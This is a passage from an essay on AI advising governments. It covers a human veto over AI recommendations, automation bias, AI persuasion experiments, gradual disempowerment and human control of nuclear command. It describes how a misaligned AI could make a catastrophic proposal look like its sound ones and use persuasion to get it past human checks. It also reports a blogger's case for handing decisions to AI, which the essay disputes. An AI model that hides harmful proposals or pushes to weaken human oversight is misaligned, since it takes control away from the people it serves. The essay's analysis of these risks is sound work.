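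Governments have begun to use simpler tools. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the state programme Engaged California used AI to organise residents' views on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg warns that a summary of 10,000 comments could easily leave out the 200 that describe harm to one neighbourhood, and that most public bodies lack the staff to check. Even a good summary does not oblige anyone to act on it, and the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* notes that such consultations often have little connection to the decisions that follow.

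These tools could help a country decide how much surveillance to accept in return for protection from epidemics. Nobody has shown that they would help hostile governments agree about nuclear weapons.

### The chess champion and the amateur

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans should make decisions in consultation with AI for a time, but thinks they should eventually hand those decisions over to it. If the AI's judgement is better, it will usually be right when the two disagree, so giving humans a veto would be like letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The blogger adds that a human working with a chess program could once beat a stronger program, but no longer can.

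Experiments give this argument some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human tended to make the results worse. But the combinations beat humans working alone, so a government with AI advice should still do better than one without it.

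Whether a veto helps depends on which recommendations people block. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 emergency measures, and 50 of them are mistakes. Assume for now that blocking a sound measure does as much harm as carrying out a mistaken one.

| | Officials who judge like amateurs | Officials who notice what the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken measures blocked | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Sound measures blocked | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
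| Bad results without a veto | 50 | 50 |
| Bad results with a veto | 210 | 29 |

In the first case the veto quadruples the number of bad results, as Bentham's Bulldog would expect. In the second it prevents almost half of them. These officials don't need to be better judges than the AI overall, as long as they make different mistakes. For instance, they might know that a hospital listed in the AI's data closed last week.

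The better the AI gets, the harder it is for a human veto to improve on it. Sound measures from this AI outnumber mistaken ones by 19 to one, so the veto helps only if officials are more than 19 times as likely to block a mistaken measure as a sound one. If the AI made only ten mistakes in 1,000 measures, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

Even the amateurs' veto helps if carrying out a mistaken measure does ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If blocking one sound measure counts as one unit of harm, the veto reduces the total from 500 units to 390. A veto is therefore most useful for actions such as launching missiles or making a ruler permanent, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

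The chess comparison also assumes that the champion is trying to win. An AI might be misaligned, and its record wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Under the earlier assumption of equal harm, the amateur officials' veto causes a net 160 units of harm. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned and will eventually propose something that does 100,000 units of harm, the expected harm from that proposal is 1,000 units. The veto is then worth keeping if the officials have more than a 16 per cent chance of stopping the proposal. That may be hard to reach, because a capable misaligned AI would try to make the harmful proposal look like its sound ones.

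Finally, Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, but a cabinet and an AI may disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, and counting their mistakes can't settle that disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a reason against the veto, because people would probably ignore an AI that told them to make sacrifices for wild animals or digital minds. But preventing extinction doesn't require anyone to accept unfamiliar moral views, since almost everyone already wants humanity to survive. If the aim is existential security, the disagreement will mostly be about what to give up for it, and the people who would have to make those sacrifices have a good claim to decide.

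Bentham's Bulldog also objects that humans may be too slow. This is a good argument for letting an AI close a border overnight, subject to human confirmation in the morning, but a poor one for letting it start a war.

### Whether advice stays advice

The veto is useful only if people can still disagree with the AI, and plenty of evidence shows that they often don't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

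Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem they had chosen because the AI of the time would get it wrong. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

Such errors have killed people in war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both men in the jet.

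People can also trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one they had seen do worse than the algorithm. So officials might follow an AI blindly for years and then abandon it after one embarrassing error, and neither habit would help them choose what to veto.

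An AI can also argue for its recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

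The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. A government could therefore limit how much an AI may write in support of a recommendation and give ministers time to read it.

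Ministers might be harder to persuade than members of the public, because they have staff and other sources. But the AI had a larger advantage with people who knew less about the issue, and most ministers know little about virology or missile radar. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which a government wouldn't normally do. An AI adviser could still learn to persuade if its developers rewarded it when officials accepted its recommendations.

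People are often right to be persuaded by a good adviser, but a misaligned adviser could use the same persuasive ability to get its one catastrophic proposal past the human veto.

People can also use AI advice to justify decisions they have already made. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* describes a 2025 American plan to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The essay argues that an AI used this way can't be an objective analyst because its sponsors have a partisan aim. In such a case, humans still decide, but the public may wrongly think a neutral machine judged the rules.

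### Gradual disempowerment

Even officials who begin by checking every AI recommendation carefully may be unable to continue. If a ministry's staff can properly check 500 recommendations a day and its AI systems come to produce 50,000, the staff can check only 1 per cent of them. The minister could tell the systems to produce fewer, but a rival ministry or a hostile state that accepted AI advice unchecked would act faster.

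Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that pressure of this kind could take power away from humanity even if no AI rebels and nobody chooses to hand power over. States and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. AI could end that need, as Carvalho also argues. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to give its citizens a say.

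Companies that profited from replacing workers could then use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their influence declined. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to survive. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people stay comfortable, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

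*Habermolt* (2026), which follows up work like the Habermas Machine, is an early sign of how this might happen. It points out that an AI mediator saves time for the organisers but not for the citizens, who still have to read, write and come back. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. This is a sensible response to a real problem, but it also moves citizens one step further from the decision.

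There is some historical reason for doubt, since people found other work when earlier machines replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. Their claim about taxes can be checked against oil states, which also live on income that needs few workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government depends less on its people for taxes, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else.

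Competition doesn't always remove slow human procedures. Democracies keep juries and parliamentary debates although faster methods are available, and they haven't lost out to states without these procedures. A law that requires companies to leave decisions to humans can also protect them from rivals that would otherwise hand those decisions to AI. States are harder to protect this way because no authority stands above them.

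Well-aligned AI advisers would probably warn people that they were losing control, but the warning would be useful only if people could then agree on limits. As in the arms game, each adviser might still recommend handing over more decisions, because its own client would fall behind by holding back.

Bentham's Bulldog objects on different grounds, arguing that losing power might be good for humanity if the AIs that gained it were wise and moral. This objection is consistent with power drifting to AI, and it makes the drift more worrying, because competition would favour fast, cheap systems that nobody had checked for alignment or anything else on the blogger's list. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI-assisted government could end in the careless handoff that supporters and opponents of AI rule both want to avoid.

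### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is the hardest test of AI-assisted government, because there may be only minutes to question the advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have promised in one form or another that humans rather than machines will control nuclear use.

How much a commitment to human control limits the use of AI depends heavily on its wording. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would allow an AI to prepare everything the decision is based on. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further and promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". But it doesn't specify how much the human must understand, or whether clicking to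 accept an AI's assessment is enough.

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar signals and tells a president that there is a 91 per cent chance of an attack. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, the same alarm meant only a 1 per cent chance when the starting estimate of the danger was lower. The president would make the final decision, but the AI would already have made the important judgement by choosing the starting estimate, which she might never see.

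The AI could also influence her by drafting the options. Military planners normally prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare. If every option the AI drafts involves a strike, she may not think to ask for another, such as calling the other side. Small technical choices could affect which options it drafts. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English.

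A human can be formally in control while knowing almost nothing. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that leaders could activate in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, and the officers were included to prevent a mistake. But the officers would have had little information except what the system provided.

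A promise about nuclear weapons also doesn't cover the conventional attacks that might lead to their use. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone reportedly damaged a Russian radar station built to detect nuclear missiles. If an AI chose such targets in a war between nuclear powers, it could disable one side's warning system and make that side's leaders fear a first strike, without deciding anything about nuclear weapons.

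Other countries also cannot easily check whether a state is keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state can change its software overnight, and no nuclear power is likely to show its rivals how its warning system works.

Governments could still make human control more meaningful by having one team assess an alarm before seeing the AI's conclusion, and giving that team direct access to the sensors. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. If the same AI had interpreted the data at every station, the officers might have had no independent way to check the alarm.

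Leaders could also rely less on warnings of an attack. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find, so its prime minister can wait to learn whether an attack is real. The United States and Russia also have submarines, but they keep land-based missiles that might be destroyed if they waited. Giving up the option to launch those missiles on a warning alone would carry some military risk, and each country would want the other to do the same. But it would give leaders hours instead of minutes to question what an AI told them, without requiring any AI to govern.
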